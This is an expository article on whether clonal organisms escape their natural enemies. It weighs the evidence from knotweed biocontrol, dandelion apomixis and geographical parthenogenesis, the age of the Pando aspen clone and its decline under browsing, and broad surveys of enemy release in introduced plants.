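Spring seems less of a problem. Jones and colleagues buried 65 containers in Ontario over winter, each with 50 psyllids, and gave them knotweed leaves at different times in spring. The insects were active by 23 March and laid viable eggs by 20 April. Those that had no leaves until mid-May survived about as well as those fed earlier, so a late spring probably doesn't starve them. But the team recovered only about 7% of the psyllids overall, so there is little evidence to judge from.

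A single genotype of knotweed has coped with climates from Italy to Sweden, while a psyllid, an insect from the same Japanese island, has not managed to follow it. The monoculture argument requires an enemy to reach the clone, but an enemy that people bring to it can still fail to spread. Some of the clone's protection now comes from predators native to its new range, which eat the psyllid. This is a form of biotic resistance, though it acts on the plant's enemy rather than the plant itself.

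### The Murakami line

The programmes have since turned to a third line of psyllid, which CABI collected in 2019 near Murakami, on the Japanese mainland. Its feeding makes knotweed leaves curl. The Netherlands approved its release in 2020, and Britain and Canada did so in 2021, according to *Seeking better versions of the same agent Aphalara itadori*.

This line does best on the hybrid, Bohemian knotweed. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises a laboratory study by Camargo and colleagues (2022) in which twice as many adults emerged on the hybrid as on either of its parents. The psyllids shortened the stems of all three knotweeds but reduced rhizome mass only in the hybrid (by 35%) and giant knotweed (by 50%). Japanese knotweed regrows from its rhizomes, so shorter stems alone may do it little lasting harm. Other lines may have the same limitation.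 Invasive Species Ireland's *Japanese knotweed (2020)* summarises a separate test of three psyllid lines at different temperatures and humidities. Two lines significantly reduced growth above ground, but there was little damage to the rhizomes.

The psyllid specializes in knotweeds, but these results don't suggest that any line of it is matched to the British clone. The Murakami line harms the clone less than it harms the hybrid, which is more genetically varied.

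Wood and colleagues reported damage at both of the first Murakami release sites in Britain, one with Japanese knotweed and one with the hybrid, but it was severe only on the hybrid. In 2023 they found the insect's overwintering form in the hybrid stand, and they planned further releases on hybrids for 2024. These were encouraging signs of survival, but they don't show that the insect has established a lasting population or reduced the knotweed. In April 2026, Jones and colleagues still described releases in Britain and elsewhere as generally failing.

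Researchers also disagree about how well the line suits the British climate. CABI chose Murakami because it considered the climates similar, but Andersen and Elkinton's modelling showed little or no similarity between Murakami's climate and that of the places where knotweed grows in Europe, and a much better match with North America. They acknowledge that a model covering a whole continent can miss smaller areas that would suit the insect.

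The United States authorised permits for the Murakami line in June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment*, the applicant expects it to do better because it comes from a place with a more suitable climate and day length, has spent less time in laboratories, and performs particularly well on the hybrid, the most abundant knotweed in the country. The Department of Agriculture plans to release it gradually and monitor the effects. If the line establishes itself, it should be a better test of enemy release for the hybrid than for Siebold's clone.

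### A fungus that cannot persist

Researchers have also considered giving knotweed back one of its diseases, a leaf spot caused by the Japanese fungus *Mycosphaerella polygoni-cuspidati*. CABI studied the fungus in two phases between 2003 and 2014 and tested it on 72 other plant species. Shaw, also of CABI, reports that it failed these tests as a classical control agent because it put an important non-target plant at risk. *Marrying classical with inundative weed biological control* describes the alternative researchers then developed, applying the fungus like a herbicide and preventing it from spreading.

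This is possible because of how the fungus reproduces. It has two mating types, and a strain of one type needs a partner of the other to make sexual spores. Unlike many fungi, it makes no asexual spores. It can, however, infect a leaf from fragments of its mycelium, the threads that form its body, so a producer can grow one mating type in bulk and apply the fragments to knotweed. According to *A Mycoherbicide*, a patent on the method, the fungus infects the leaves but produces no spores, so it can't spread beyond the treated site. Shaw adds that this preparation cannot infect the non-target plants, whereas the complete fungus put one of them at risk. When he wrote, the project still needed a licence for field trials.

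This preparation is a limited test of enemy release. In Japan, the fungus can return every year and spread from plant to plant, so its effect can increase with the size of the stand. But the single mating type has to be reapplied each time. Spraying it on some plots and not others could still show how much leaf spot slows knotweed's growth, but not whether a self-sustaining disease would have kept the plant in check.

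### How much of the invasion does release explain?

The history of the introductions suggests that losing enemies was not enough alone. Giant knotweed also came to Europe from East Asia as an ornamental, and presumably left most of its specialist enemies behind, yet it is less common and less aggressive than Japanese knotweed. The plant at Chiswick had the same advantage but grew poorly.

Irimia and colleagues mention a lag of about fifty years between knotweed's introduction and its expansion as an invader. The plant was free of most of its old enemies from the start, so their absence can't explain why the expansion began when it did, though it could have made the expansion faster. Even a fast-growing population takes time to become noticeable when it starts from one garden plant.

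Knotweed clearly suffers less damage in its introduced ranges, which plausibly helps it grow into larger stands. But no study has yet shown that this relief caused the invasion, or how much smaller the invasion would have been without it. Even if a psyllid succeeded in controlling knotweed, that would show only that an enemy can reduce it today.

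## Do dandelion clones escape their enemies?

The common dandelion, *Taraxacum officinale*, can clone itself by apomixis, which means making seed without fertilisation, so that the offspring copy the mother's genes. Some dandelions reproduce sexually. The sexual plants have two sets of eight chromosomes, while most clonal ones have three sets and are called triploids. Researchers can compare clonal and sexual dandelions that live with similar enemies, which they cannot do with knotweed in Britain.

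### How a dandelion makes seed without fertilisation

A sexual plant makes its egg cells by meiosis, a form of cell division that shuffles the chromosomes and halves their number. Fertilisation then restores the full number. A triploid can't do this reliably, because three sets of chromosomes don't divide evenly into two. Van Dijk, Op den Camp and Schauer (2020), in *Genetic Dissection of Apomixis in Dandelions Identifies a Dominant Parthenogenesis Locus*, describe how clonal dandelions get round the problem:

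1. A cell in the young seed goes through a modified meiosis that skips both the shuffling and the halving. It produces two spores with all 24 of the mother's chromosomes, and one of these gives rise to an egg cell.
2. The egg cell grows into an embryo without a sperm cell.
3. A neighbouring cell grows, also without fertilisation, into endosperm, the tissue that feeds the embryo. An embryo without endosperm dies.

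Unlike many other apomictic plants, a dandelion doesn't need pollen to start the endosperm, so a single plant can produce a full head of seed with no other dandelion for miles. At least part of this ability has a simple genetic basis. The review *Engineering apomixis in crops* describes work that traced the egg's growth without fertilisation to one gene, where a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself into the stretch that controls when the gene is active.

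### How new clones arise

Most clonal dandelions still make pollen, although they don't need it to produce seeds. Stockholm University's *Pollenless dandelions may affect the future of insects* (2026) attributes this to their ancestry. In southern Europe, clonal dandelions grow near sexual ones, and their pollen sometimes fertilises a sexual plant. Some of the resulting seedlings are clonal, and because they descend from a sexual plant, they often make pollen too. These new clones can then spread north.

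Van Dijk and colleagues made such a cross in a greenhouse. They put pollen from a Dutch triploid on 62 flower heads of a sexual plant from France and got only 192 viable seeds, whereas crosses between two sexual plants give about 100 seeds per head. Of the seedlings, 96 had two sets of chromosomes, 95 had three and one had four. Of the 94 triploids the team could test, 29 made clonal seed, as did the plant with four sets, so the cross founded 30 clones. Each probably had its own genotype, because clonal dandelions make their pollen by ordinary meiosis, which shuffles the chromosomes.

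The figure of 29 is about what one would expect if clonal reproduction depended on three separate genes. Suppose the Dutch plant had three copies of each gene, only one of which was the version needed for apomixis. A pollen grain with two sets of chromosomes carries two of the three copies, so it has a two in three chance of including the right one. The chance of getting all three genes right is

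(2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%

which predicts 28 clonal plants out of 94. The individual steps fit less neatly. Nearly 95% of the offspring with the modified meiosis also formed some endosperm without fertilisation, far more than two thirds, so the genetics of endosperm formation remain unclear.

None of the offspring with two sets of chromosomes was clonal. Van Dijk and colleagues had earlier suggested that the gene behind the modified meiosis kills pollen grains that carry it and have only one set of chromosomes. If so, pollen can pass on clonal reproduction only to offspring with at least three sets. This makes it hard to tell whether clonal dandelions owe their success to cloning or to their extra chromosomes.

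### A field of many clones

A lawn full of dandelions usually contains many clones, though it may look like one. For *Population structure, seasonal genotypic differentiation, and clonal diversity of weedy dandelions*, Mazumder and Kesseli (2021) sampled flowering plants at a monument, a cemetery and a farm in the Boston area every month from April to November for two years. They took leaves from plants at least four metres apart and compared the plants at six highly variable stretches of DNA.

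The 456 plants with complete results belonged to 256 genotypes, 202 of which appeared only once. The most common genotype appeared 32 times, or in 7% of the plants, and the four most common together made up about 23%. All four grew at all three sites.

Most of this variety seems to come from sexual reproduction. If mutation had produced it locally, many clones should have been near-copies of one another, but only one pair differed by a single variant at a single marker, while the others differed at several markers. European settlers introduced dandelions to North America, and nobody has found sexual ones there. Mazumder and Kesseli therefore think sexual crosses in Europe probably produced the clones, which then arrived as seed, though they could not rule out some undetected sex near Boston. An earlier study in Ohio and Kentucky gave mutation a larger role, but it used markers that mutate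 quickly.

Dandelions in eastern Germany show a similar pattern of a few common clones and many rare ones. De Giorgi, Roscher and Durka (2024), in *Effects of species diversity on trait expression of the clonal herb*, found 62 clones among 222 plants, most from plots that researchers had sown with seed 17 years earlier. Five clones made up 43% of the plants in those plots. The seed came from a commercial supplier, so the mix of clones may not be typical of a wild meadow.

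The mix of clones also changes. In Boston, the fourth most common clone appeared 17 times in 2017 and not at all in 2018. It may have died out at these sites, or Mazumder and Kesseli may have missed it. Meanwhile, new clones arrive as seed from elsewhere. Because the common dandelion is a changing set of clones, its success as a species is weak evidence of how a uniform population would fare.

Individual dandelion clones are a closer match for knotweed. Botanists have named hundreds of European clones as "microspecies", and some are widespread. Majeský, Vašut and colleagues studied nine of them across Central Europe in *The Pattern of Genetic Variability in Apomictic Clones of Taraxacum officinale* (2012), sampling one plant per site. In one microspecies, all 23 plants matched at all six genetic markers. The others varied somewhat, mostly through mutation.

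Members of a clone may also come to differ in the chemical marks on their DNA. Preite, Oplaat and colleagues (2018) raised two microspecies from the Czech Republic and Finland for three generations and found that inherited differences in these marks built up (*Increased transgenerational epigenetic variation, but not predictable epigenetic variants, after environmental exposure*). In the Finnish plants, treatment with salicylic acid, a hormone involved in defence against disease, increased the changes in the offspring. But the changes did not follow a consistent pattern, and nobody has shown that they affect resistance.

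Even a widespread clone usually grows among other clones, which should make it harder for an enemy matched to it to spread. In Lively's model, a strain that can infect only the most common Boston clone would spread if the infectious particles from each case reached more than 14 other plants. In a uniform stand, they would need to reach more than one. At the farm, where the same clone made up 21 of 116 plants, the threshold is about six.

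These thresholds are probably too high for a real field. Most dandelion seeds land near their parent, so neighbours are more likely to belong to the same clone, and Mazumder and Kesseli avoided sampling close neighbours. A rust fungus whose spores blow across a whole meadow might exceed the threshold anyway.

### Fewer enemies in the north

Sexual and clonal dandelions grow together in south-central Europe, but only clonal ones grow as far north as Scandinavia. Biologists call this pattern geographical parthenogenesis. It is common in plants and animals that have both sexual and asexual forms, and the asexual forms usually occupy larger areas and reach further towards the poles.

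One possible reason is the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that parasites adapt to whichever host genotypes are common, giving rare ones an advantage. *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency* explains that this favours sex because sexual reproduction keeps producing rare genotypes.

If enemies are scarcer in the north, clones there would lose less by being genetically uniform and could benefit from not needing a mate. This resembles enemy release, except that the dandelions spread within their native range. Verhoeven and Biere (2013), in *Geographic parthenogenesis and plant-enemy interactions in the common dandelion*, tested whether enemies are scarcer in the north.

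In spring 2005 they surveyed 18 populations in meadows and pastures from eastern France to southern Sweden, a span of about nine degrees of latitude. All eight northern populations, in Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, were wholly clonal. Of the ten southern ones, five were wholly sexual, three mixed and two wholly clonal. In each population they checked 100 plants for rust along five 20-metre transects. In 12 populations they also opened 100 flower heads to look for larvae of *Glocianus punctiger*, a weevil that specialises in dandelions and can eat up to 30% of the seeds in a head.

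Verhoeven and Biere tested soil microbes separately in a greenhouse. They mixed soil from four northern and four southern sites with water, then added the filtered liquid to young dandelions growing in sterilised sand. They tested plants from each of the eight sites with liquid from each site, using 15 plants per combination (960 in all), and grew another 240 plants without the liquid. After four weeks, they dried and weighed the shoots.

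| | Southern sites | Northern sites |
|---|---|---|
| Flower heads with weevil larvae (average) | 37% | 13% |
| Plants with rust (average) | 26% | 7% |
| Effect of each site's soil on growth (range) | 1% to 14% less | 9% less to 6% more |

All three comparisons point in the same direction, but the evidence is weak. The difference in weevils is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.045), the difference between soils just misses it (p = 0.051), and the difference in rust is well short of it (p = 0.12).

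Damage did not fall steadily with latitude either. Weevils occupied 37% of the heads at one Danish site and 1% at a Swedish site only slightly further north. Six of the eight northern populations had no rust, but one in the Netherlands had it on 49% of plants. Latitude was also not the only difference between north and south. The southern sites were at 251 to 789 metres above sea level, while no northern site was above 226 metres.

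The weevil evidence is the strongest statistically but may be the least relevant to the Red Queen hypothesis, which requires enemies that do better on some genotypes than on others. The weevil is a specialist, but nobody knows whether it does better on some dandelion clones than on others. Rusts are better candidates, because at least one species that attacks dandelions infects some genotypes more readily than others. But Verhoeven and Biere did not identify the rusts they found, and rust gave the weakest result of the three.

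### Do the clones resist attack?

A field survey can't show whether northern dandelions have little rust because few spores reach them or because the clones there resist it. Verhoeven and Biere acknowledge this and treat the amount of infection as only a rough guide to the risk.

The greenhouse experiment avoids part of this problem because it grew plants from every site in every soil. But it measured how harmful the soils were and did not compare the resistance of clones with that of sexual plants. It also found no clear sign that soil microbes had adapted to their local dandelions. Plant growth in soil from the plants' own site was not significantly different from growth in soil from elsewhere (p = 0.15), and the populations did not clearly differ in how they responded to particular soils. Many of these populations were genetically mixed, so the experiment could easily have missed a microbe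 that harmed only one clone.

Of the two wholly clonal populations in the south, one had rust on 40% of its plants and weevils in 34% of its heads, about as much as the sexual populations nearby. The other had rust on only 5% of its plants, and Verhoeven and Biere did not check it for weevils. Clonal plants are evidently not immune to either enemy, but two populations are too few to compare their resistance with that of sexual plants.

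Verhoeven and Biere say their results are consistent with enemies favouring sex but do not directly confirm it. Other things that change from south to north could produce the same pattern. They suggest that finding the same link between enemies and sex in randomly chosen populations would be better evidence. Within their southern group, populations with more clonal plants tended to have less rust and fewer weevils, but the trends were not statistically significant. Parasites might also favour diversity more than sex itself, in which case a varied group of clones could do as well as a sexual population.

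### Chromosomes, ice and lone founders

The extra chromosomes of clonal dandelions might explain their northern range. *Geographical Parthenogenesis in Alpine and Arctic Plants* (Hörandl, 2023) reviews evidence that clonal forms with extra sets of chromosomes, including those of the common dandelion, tend to grow in colder climates than their sexual relatives. A worldwide study also found that plants with extra sets, including sexual ones, are more common in colder places.

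But extra chromosome sets can't fully explain geographical parthenogenesis. In the cases Hörandl compared, clonal plants with extra sets did not have significantly larger or more polar ranges than other clonal plants. Verhoeven and Biere add that the pattern can appear in plants whose sexual and asexual forms have the same number of chromosomes. These comparisons cover many plants, so extra sets could still matter for dandelions.

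Another possible explanation is that clonal dandelions live in the north today mainly because they got there first. They colonised the large areas of open ground left when the ice retreated from northern Europe about 10,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age. Something similar seems to have happened with alpine hawkweed, a relative of the dandelion. Only its triploid clonal form colonised formerly glaciated parts of the Alps and Scandinavia, while the sexual form remained in the Carpathians.

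Clones may have got there first because a single plant can start a population. This advantage is called Baker's law, and it should be large for dandelions. Sexual dandelions can't normally fertilise themselves, so a seed that lands far from any other dandelion grows into a plant with no mate. A clonal seed could fill the area with its descendants. Hörandl found that clonal plants that don't need pollen, like clonal dandelions, tend to have larger and more polar ranges than clonal plants that do. She found no significant link between this independence from pollen and formerly glaciated areas, possibly because there were too few cases.

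In a simulation of an alpine buttercup, the clonal form recolonised the Alps much more efficiently after the ice age even though it set fewer seeds. *Correlations of polyploidy and apomixis with elevation and associated environmental gradients* notes that the founding advantage described by Baker's law explains the long-distance spread of clonal plants well, but not their strong tendency to grow at high elevations.

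It is also less obvious why sexual dandelions have not followed the clones north in the thousands of years since. Pollen might be part of the answer. A sexual seedling growing among northern clones would receive mostly their pollen, and in Van Dijk and colleagues' cross such pollen produced only about 3% of the usual number of seeds. Foreign pollen can also cause a sexual dandelion to fertilise itself, which would give it more seeds, but they would be inbred. Clones could therefore keep sexual plants out of the north even if enemies were equally common everywhere.

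Hörandl concludes that plant studies have not supported the idea that clones do better in cold places because they have fewer enemies there. Verhoeven and Biere's results don't contradict her, because they show only that enemies may be scarcer where the clones live. A better-supported explanation is that a single clone can found a population, although a lack of enemies could also help.

### Are common clones attacked more than rare ones?

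The Red Queen hypothesis also predicts that, at any latitude, enemies that adapt to common genotypes should eventually attack the most common dandelion clones in a field more than the rare ones. Verhoeven and Biere cite evidence from other plants that rusts can track common host genotypes, but there seems to be no direct test in the common dandelion. The Boston and German studies identified clones but did not record disease, while Verhoeven and Biere recorded disease without identifying individual clones.

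A test would need to record both the clone identity and the rust infection of the same plants. If rust infected all clones at the same rate, the most common Boston clone would make up about 7% of the infected plants, as it does of all plants. A much higher share would suggest that the rust had adapted to that clone, though the clone might instead be susceptible to most strains. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could expose common and rare clones to local and distant rust strains in a greenhouse. If local strains had adapted to the common clone, they should infect it more readily than distant strains do.

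A single survey might still mislead, because enemies take time to adapt. A clone may become common because local enemies can't yet infect it well. In wild populations of water fleas, the most common clone was often less infected than the others, but over later generations it declined in lakes with parasites and not in lakes without them. A dandelion survey would therefore have to follow the same clones for several years, because a low infection rate in the most common clone at the start would not show that it had escaped its enemies for good.

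## Why has the Pando aspen lasted, and what threatens it?

Pando is a clone of quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) near Fish Lake in Utah. It covers about 43 hectares, and its stems are, or once were, connected by roots. At an estimated 5.8 million kilograms, it may be the heaviest organism on Earth. All of it grew from one seed (Volkava and Riha, 2024, *Growing old while staying young*).

The usual figure of 47,000 stems is an old estimate from sampling, not a census, as UAI Notícias' *Nos EUA, uma floresta com milhares de troncos é um único organismo* (2026) notes. The number also depends on which stems are counted. Rogers and McAvoy (2018), in *Mule deer impede Pando’s recovery*, recorded the density of living trees at least eight centimetres thick in three parts of the clone. Multiplying those densities by the areas gives about 18,000 trees, although the counts varied widely from plot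 to plot. The rest of the 47,000 would have to be thinner stems and young shoots.

### How botanists identified the clone

Botanists first described Pando as a single clone in the 1970s, based on the shape of its leaves and other visible traits. But separate clones can look alike, especially if they are related. So in *“Pando” Lives*, DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008) sampled 209 stems on a 50-metre grid and compared them at seven microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between individuals. One genotype filled almost exactly the area the earlier botanists had drawn. They also found 40 other genotypes right next to it, so Pando is a genetically uniform patch in a varied forest.

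### How old is it?

Tree rings can date only the individual stems, which seldom live longer than about 130 years, so early estimates of the whole clone's age relied on indirect clues. According to Discover, the botanist Burton Barnes suggested that aspen clones in the western United States might be a million years old or more, partly because some of their leaves resembled fossils. That resemblance could show that a type of leaf is old, but not that any one plant has lived that long. Rogers and McAvoy instead thought that Pando probably began after the last ice age, which would make it at most 14,000 years old.

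Somatic mutations, which arise in body cells during growth, offer a more direct way to estimate the clone's age. After two stems separate, each gathers its own mutations, so the number of differences between them indicates how long ago they shared an ancestor. *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth’s Oldest Living Organism, Pando* (Pineau, Mock and colleagues, 2024) used this method to estimate that the clone is 16,000 to 80,000 years old. The revised paper, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth’s largest organisms, Pando* (2026), lowered the range to between 12,000 and 37,000 years.

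For the revised estimate, the team found 3,942 apparent mutations in leaves from 89 stems across the clone and used them to reconstruct a family tree of the samples. They converted the depth of the tree into years using a rate of about 1.3 mutations per ten billion DNA letters per year. To check for errors, they sequenced 12 samples eight more times. The original single pass had detected only about a fifth of the apparent mutations found in the repeats. Either a single pass misses most of the real mutations or most of the apparent ones are mistakes, so the team calculated ages for both cases.

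| Assumption | Age from samples across the clone | Age from two small areas |
|---|---|---|
| All detected mutations are real and none are missing | 34,100 years | 31,400 years |
| 80% of real mutations are missing | 36,400 years | 37,100 years |
| Only 20% of detected mutations are real | 17,200 years | 12,200 years |

This wide range does not account for uncertainty in the mutation rate, which comes from another tree species. If aspen mutates twice as fast as that species, every age in the table halves, so 12,000 years is not a firm minimum.

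The journal eLife published the paper with two critical reviews and, in its own assessment, called the evidence on the clone's age "incomplete". One reviewer doubted that the data could date the clone at all. Stems that share a mutation should tend to stand close together, but across the whole clone they were 264 metres apart on average, compared with 280 metres expected by chance. The reviewer took this as a sign that many of the mutations were false. Pineau and her colleagues suggest that spreading roots may have mixed the lineages, or that many mutations never pass into new stems. At closer range, neighbouring leaves did share more mutations than distant ones, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

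Sediment from Fish Lake contains pollen from the aspen's genus throughout the last 15,000 years, and traces from as far back as about 60,000 years ago. Local glaciers seem to have stayed at elevations above Pando's present one. Aspens could therefore have lived there through the last ice age, but the pollen can't show whether Pando was among them.

### A clone among its old enemies

Enemy release cannot explain Pando's survival, because it requires a move to a new range. Pando stands within the native range of quaking aspen, which runs from the northern forests of North America to central Mexico, and it lives among enemies that evolved with its species. Clonal dandelions could have reached the north ahead of some of their enemies, but Pando has spread only as far as its roots have grown.

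This doesn't mean that a matched enemy has attacked Pando and failed. Caterpillars and canker fungi damage quaking aspens elsewhere, but there seems to be no published survey of Pando's own insects and diseases. Richmond Times-Dispatch's *The world's largest organism* lists disease as a lesser cause of the clone's decline but doesn't name one. Science Friday's *Pando, One Of Earth’s Largest Living Organisms* mentions that connected stems may share disease as well as food, so an infection might spread without travelling through the air. The site is fairly dry and gets most of its water as snow, which may hold back fungi that need wet leaves, but nobody seems to have tested this.

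### Why might it have survived?

The best-supported explanation for Pando's survival is that it replaces its stems. If it is 12,000 years old and a stem lasts about 110 years, it has had more than a hundred generations of stems. Rogers and Gale (2017), in *Restoration of the iconic Pando aspen clone*, classify it as stable aspen, a type of forest in which new shoots fill small gaps as old trees die, without conifers taking over. The clone can outlive a storm, or a disease that kills only trunks, as long as its roots survive.

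However, all aspens can regrow from their roots, so this doesn't explain why Pando became so much larger than its neighbours. One possible reason is that Pando is triploid, meaning it has three sets of chromosomes. Rogers and McAvoy cite tree-ring measurements showing that triploid aspens in and around Pando grew faster than those with two sets, especially when young. They suggest that Pando's shoots survived by quickly growing out of reach of browsing animals, although growing fast left them with weaker chemical defences. They had not tested this explanation.

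Growing new stems also gives Pando limited protection against an enemy that can overcome its defences. New shoots have the same defences as the stems they replace, so an enemy that stays in the grove can attack them too.

Pando's varied surroundings could make a strain matched to it less likely to arrive. A strain able to infect only Pando would find no other hosts nearby, and strains that thrive on the neighbours might fail on Pando. In Lively's model, the share of hosts susceptible to a matched strain, g, is tiny across the region but 1 within Pando, so varied neighbours might delay the strain's arrival without slowing its spread much once it got in. But varied neighbours might also support a wider range of strains, making it more likely that one matches Pando. Nobody has measured either effect at Pando.

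Somatic mutations might have made some stems more resistant than others. To protect the clone, such a mutation would have to pass through the roots into many new stems, and there is no evidence of one in Pando. The team that dated the clone found the most mutations in leaves, which fall every autumn, and fewer in roots and branches. Selection among stems could still keep the clone vigorous without giving it new defences. Volkava and Riha argue that healthy parts of a plant can outgrow and replace parts with harmful mutations.

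Luck is harder to rule out. Volkava and Riha report that other researchers have called the oldest trees "lottery winners", because they live 10 to 20 times as long as is usual for their species, while most of their contemporaries die early from competition, browsing, disease or accident. If an aspen clone had a 5% chance of dying out in any century (an invented figure), about 1 in 470 would last 12,000 years. A region with many thousands of clones should then contain some that old, even if none had any special protection, and people would study those rather than the ones that had vanished. But only about 1 in 175 million would last 37,000 years, so luck alone explains a younger Pando much more easily than an older one. The risk probably also falls as a clone grows, because a single fire or landslide is less likely to destroy all of it.

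### Do old clones wear out?

Mutations could also harm an ageing clone. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, examined 20 male aspen clones in British Columbia. They estimated each clone's age from the mutations that had built up at 14 microsatellites, using 719 stems in all. They then counted the viable pollen grains in each clone's catkins, or hanging flower clusters.

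Older clones made less viable pollen. The average loss was 8%, but the oldest clone had less than a quarter of its original fertility. The age of the individual stem made little difference. Ally and colleagues estimated that a clone would take between about 500 and 20,000 years to lose its male fertility completely, depending on how they calibrated the mutation clock.

Their preferred explanation is that selection within a clone acts on growth but not on sexual reproduction. A mutation that weakens roots or shoots puts the affected stems at a disadvantage, but one that harms only the pollen can spread through the clone unchecked. Some mutations may instead improve growth while harming pollen, but the team found no sign that less fertile stems grew faster.

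Pando was not in the study, and its three sets of chromosomes could reduce its fertility at any age, as they do in dandelions. Losing pollen need not shorten the life of a grove that renews itself from its roots, but it would make it harder for the clone to leave offspring elsewhere if its site became unsuitable. Ally and colleagues conclude that ageing is inevitable in aspen clones, but they showed a decline only in male fertility, not in growth or survival.

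### Too few young stems

Pando's more immediate problem is that its old stems are dying and few young ones are growing up to replace them. Rogers and McAvoy surveyed the whole clone in June 2016 and 2017, using 65 randomly placed plots. In each plot, they counted trees, shoots and animal droppings along two 30-by-2-metre strips and checked the shoots for missing buds.

The plots were in three zones. The first had no fence. Managers fenced the second in 2013 and treated about a third of it by burning, cutting trees or removing shrubs. They fenced the third in 2014 but saved money by reusing part of a fence from 1992.

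| | No fence | 2013 fence | 2014 fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 21 hectares | 7 hectares | 15 hectares |
| Shoots up to 2 metres tall, per hectare | 299 | 1,698 | 151 |
| Average share of shoots with browsing damage | 55% | 0% | 24% |
| Taller stems under 8 cm thick, per hectare | 16 | 60 | 1,204 |

Rogers and Gale cite 1,200 shoots per hectare as the minimum needed to replace a stand, and only the 2013 zone had that many. The high figure for taller stems in the 2014 zone is misleading because those stems all came from one patch that managers had cut and fenced in 1992. Elsewhere in that zone, deer were getting through the fence, and shoots were no more common than in unfenced areas.

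Managers had not assigned the fences at random, so other differences between the zones could have affected the result. Rogers and Gale's earlier experiment helps because they followed the same plots over time. They first counted shoots in 2014, just after the 2013 fence went up and before burning, cutting or shrub removal began. Over two years, the total rose from 97 to 428 in 21 plots inside the fence, but only from 6 to 12 in six plots outside it. Burning, cutting and shrub removal increased regrowth further, but fencing alone produced enough shoots to replace the dying trees. Evidently, the roots could still renew the grove when animals stopped eating the shoots.

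Rogers and McAvoy compared aerial photographs from six years between 1939 and 2011 to find out when Pando's decline began. The forest thinned over that period, and from the 1970s onwards new trees were not filling the gaps. Roads, holiday cabins and a campground expanded over the same decades. Rogers and McAvoy suggest that people gave deer a refuge by removing their predators and banning hunting near the recreation sites. The photographs can't show which animals ate the young trees.

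### Deer or cattle?

Rogers and McAvoy blamed mainly mule deer, because shoots were scarcer where deer droppings were more common. The number of shoots was only weakly linked to browsing damage, possibly because many plots had almost no shoots left to inspect. Cattle also graze at Pando for about two weeks a year, and a sound fence keeps out both animals, so the recovery inside it doesn't show which one does more harm.

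In *What's eating the Pando Clone* (2019), Western Watersheds Project, an environmental group that campaigns against livestock grazing on public land, disputes the focus on deer. It argues that brief visits by cattle are a major cause of the decline and that deer browse more lightly but continuously. Cattle can't be the whole explanation, because shoots also fail near the campground and cabins, where cattle are not allowed.

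In *Pando's pulse*, Rogers (2022) revisited 64 of the plots and attributed the continuing damage to wild and domestic animals. He described the clone as "breaking up", with its parts developing differently depending on how well they were protected. Utah State University, where he works, reports that about 16% of Pando had adequate fencing and that new shoots there were surviving to become trees. Managers had only recently repaired the fence around more than a third of the clone, and nearly half had no fence. UAI Notícias reports that Friends of Pando saw local improvements in 2025 and 2026, but these fall well short of a general recovery.

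### Why this is not a matched enemy

Mule deer and cattle are generalists, so they don't need to overcome Pando's particular genotype to eat it. Rogers and McAvoy describe similar damage to genetically diverse aspen forests across North America and Europe. Pando's decline is therefore not an example of the danger the monoculture argument describes, even though it threatens an entire clone.

Uniformity could still make the damage worse. Aspens contain bitter compounds called phenolic glycosides that can deter deer, and the amount depends partly on genotype. If Pando produces little of them, all its young shoots are probably about equally easy to eat, whereas a mixed stand might include some that deer avoid. Rogers and McAvoy suspected that Pando was poorly defended but had no measurements to confirm it. Researchers could test this by planting unfenced shoots from Pando and the 40 genotypes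 next to it together, then seeing whether deer preferred Pando's.

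## How common is enemy release, and how long does it last?

Knotweed left many enemies behind in Japan, but nobody has shown how much this helped it spread. Research on other introduced species often leaves the same question unanswered, because people use "enemy release" for three different findings: fewer enemy species attack an organism in its introduced range, it suffers less damage there, or its population grows faster because of the reduced damage. Only the third meets the full definition, and it is the hardest to measure.

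### Why a short list of enemies is not enough

A count of enemy species gives each equal weight, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose ten fungi attack a plant in its native range and one causes 90% of the damage. If only that fungus follows the plant abroad, the plant escapes 90% of its enemy species but only 10% of the damage.

Counting enemies can also miss a real reduction in harm. *Pythium*, a group of soil pathogens that rot roots, occurs both in the black cherry tree's native American range and in Europe, where the tree is invasive, so a list of enemies would show no release. But Reinhart, Van der Putten and Clay found that American strains killed at least 64% more black cherry seedlings than European strains did.

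Less damage also doesn't always mean more plants. Suppose a stand drops 1,000 seeds a year but has bare ground for only ten seedlings. If insects eat half the seeds, the other 500 can still fill the ten places, so removing the insects adds no plants. On open ground that few seeds reach, the same insects could slow the plant's spread considerably.

As with knotweed, a direct test of whether enemy release speeds growth would need to change only the enemies. The large comparisons below only count enemies or measure damage.

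### Evidence that introduced species leave enemies behind

In 2003, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 European flowering plant species in their native Europe and in the United States, where they now grow wild. They chose the species at random from all such plants and searched databases for reports of viruses and three groups of fungi (rusts, smuts and powdery mildews) on each species in both places. According to Torchin and Mitchell (2004), the plants had escaped more than 90% of their native fungi and viruses. Torchin and Mitchell also reviewed all the published studies they could find, and introduced plants had generally escaped more than half of their native parasites.

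The random choice of species matters because a sample of notorious weeds might have exaggerated the effect. But databases contain only reported diseases, and plant pathologists may have looked harder in one range than in the other. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) later analysed 124 of these species in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*. Their main results did not change when they adjusted for how much had been written about each species.

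Enemies that make the journey can still die out. Many parasites need a minimum density of hosts to keep spreading, and Torchin and Mitchell point out that a newly arrived population may be too sparse to sustain them. A small founding population also tends to be genetically uniform. A single imported plant that founds a clone can bring only the enemies living on it, so introduced clones may be unusually free of enemies simply because so few individuals arrived.

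*The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest field comparison of this kind for damage. The team studied 16 European herbs at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia, excluding any species that Australians were actively controlling with introduced enemies. At each site, they aimed to examine ten leaves on each of at least 12 plants per species. They surveyed each continent in its own peak growing season, which the knotweed survey did less successfully. Xirocostas estimated all the damage by eye, in 11,600 observations. She knew which continent she was on, which could have biased her estimates, but digital measurements of a subsample agreed with them to within 1%.

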